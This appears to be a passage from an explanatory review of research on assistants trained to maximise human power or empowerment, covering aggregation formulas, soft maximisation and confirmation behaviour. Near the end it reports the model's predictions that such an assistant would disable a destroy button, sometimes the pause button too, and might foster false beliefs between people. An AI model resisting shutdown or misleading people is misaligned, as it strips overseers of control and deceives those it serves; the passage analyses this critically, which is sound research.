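One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts, in which people had to fetch a key before they could enter their goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander collected significantly more reward, but the user collected significantly less. In one layout that the researchers describe in detail, both people were still better off than with a random assistant.

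The joint objective gives the assistant's buyer and a passer-by equal weight, which may not be right. It also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which becomes unrealistic in a crowd. And the total can rise even when one person loses all their empowerment, for example if one person gains 3 bits and another loses the only 2 they had.

### An objective for many people

Heitzig and Potham designed their objective to limit such trades. They first calculate each person's individual power $I_h$, then combine the results into an aggregate power for everyone in state $s$:

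$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}.$$

The parameter $\xi$ sets the aversion to inequality. A person with little power contributes a large term to the sum, and a very powerful person contributes almost nothing. The table gives the result for two people whose power totals 4 bits, with $\xi = 1$.

| First person | Second person | Aggregate power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| 3 bits | 1 bit | 0.68 bits |
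| 4 bits | 0 bits | −0.09 bits |

Giving the first person more power would never raise the aggregate power in the last row above 0 bits. Two people with 1 bit each have an aggregate power of 0 bits, so the assistant will never take one person's last bit to give more to the other.

This protection weakens as the number of people grows. Heitzig and Potham prove that taking someone's last bit can't be worthwhile if at most $2^\xi - 1$ others benefit, each starting from 1 bit. With $\xi = 1$, this guarantee covers only one beneficiary. If two other people each went from 1 bit to more than 2 bits, aggregate power would rise even though the third person had lost their only choice. To protect one person against a million beneficiaries, $\xi$ would have to be about 20. Guaranteeing everyone a last choice in a large society would require a very large $\xi$ or a separate rule.

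A similar calculation combines aggregate power over time and over uncertain futures. Let $P_k$ be the aggregate power $k$ steps from now. For each possible future, the assistant adds up

$$D = 2^{-\eta P_0} + \gamma_r\,2^{-\eta P_1} + \gamma_r^2\,2^{-\eta P_2} + \cdots$$

and then averages over the possible futures to get the long-term power:

$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\big[D^{\rho}\big].$$

Here $\gamma_r$ is the robot's discount factor, $\eta$ sets the aversion to inequality between moments, and $\rho$ the aversion to uncertainty. With little discounting and $\eta = 1$, 2 bits today and 2 bits tomorrow beat 3 bits on one day and 1 on the other, for the same reason that equal shares won in the table. The assistant therefore tends to avoid making people powerless for a while in exchange for more power later.

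The assistant does not simply choose the action with the highest long-term power. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to

$$2^{\beta_r Q_r(s,a)},$$

where $Q_r$ is the long-term power that the assistant expects after the action. This is soft maximisation. With $\beta_r = 5$, an action that promises 1 bit more than another is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham chose this rule because the model of the world will contain errors and the formula will leave out some aspects of power. An assistant that always took the top-scoring action would be more likely to exploit those flaws.

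Softness also has a drawback. If there is one best action and 32 others that are each 1 bit worse, an assistant with $\beta_r = 5$ takes one of the worse actions half the time. Some of these may be actions that nobody would want an assistant to take even occasionally. The value of $\beta_r$ that protects adequately against errors therefore depends on how many bad actions are available.

### Predicted behaviour and the evidence

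Heitzig and Potham prove several predictions in small models, including the limit on menus. Another prediction is about orders given by mistake. Suppose a person wants one of two things and errs 10% of the time, both when giving an order and when confirming it. If they fail to confirm, they start again. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the person's capability is 0.891 if the assistant obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two. The assistant will therefore tend to ask once and then obey. It has more reason to wait if an action is irreversible, but if it never obeyed, the person would have no choice at all.

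A third model predicts that the assistant will make binding commitments. People can plan better if they know what a button or a command will do, so a promise to respond in a fixed way makes more goals attainable. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham strengthen this incentive by assuming that people expect the worst action the assistant hasn't ruled out. They say they made this assumption for its effect on the assistant, not because it is realistic.

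The model's prediction about shutdown is less reassuring. A person may have one button that pauses the assistant and another that destroys it, and the assistant can disable either. It usually leaves the pause button working, since pausing it is one of the person's options. But in most cases it disables the destroy button, because destruction would permanently end its help. If it expects people to press the buttons often, or considers its help very valuable, it may disable the pause button too.

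So the old incentive to resist shutdown returns, this time on the person's behalf. Heitzig and Potham reply that the assistant resists only when this increases human power as the formula measures it, and they leave open whether that is undesirable. But the assistant relies on its own estimate of how useful it is. People have good reason to switch off an assistant that overrates itself, and such an assistant is also more likely to stop them. To reduce people's dependence on the assistant, Heitzig and Potham suggest making it assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or even against human power.

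The paper also offers predictions without a formal analysis. The assistant would probably share resources fairly evenly, hesitate to hand over dangerous tools and follow social norms that help people coordinate. It might also mislead people about one another. If two people would cooperate only because each wrongly believed that the other was sure to, the assistant would have a reason to encourage these false beliefs, since they would help both people attain their goals. Penalising the assistant for the gap between people's beliefs about others' behaviour and how those others actually behave might prevent this. An assistant doing research could also gain more power than the people it serves if it alone understood some of the findings.

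The 2025 preprint includes one test of the approach, a small grid world with a robot and a simulated person behind a locked door. The person's goal was to reach a green square, but the robot had no information about this goal and treated every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

This shows that a robot can learn a useful sequence of actions from the objective alone. But the experiment involved only one person, so it could not test the aversion to inequality. It also does not distinguish individual power from empowerment, since opening the door and stepping aside increases both. The preprints use mathematical models to describe situations in which the two would lead to different behaviour, such as long menus, mistaken orders and shutdown buttons, but do not test these situations in experiments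 with trained assistants.
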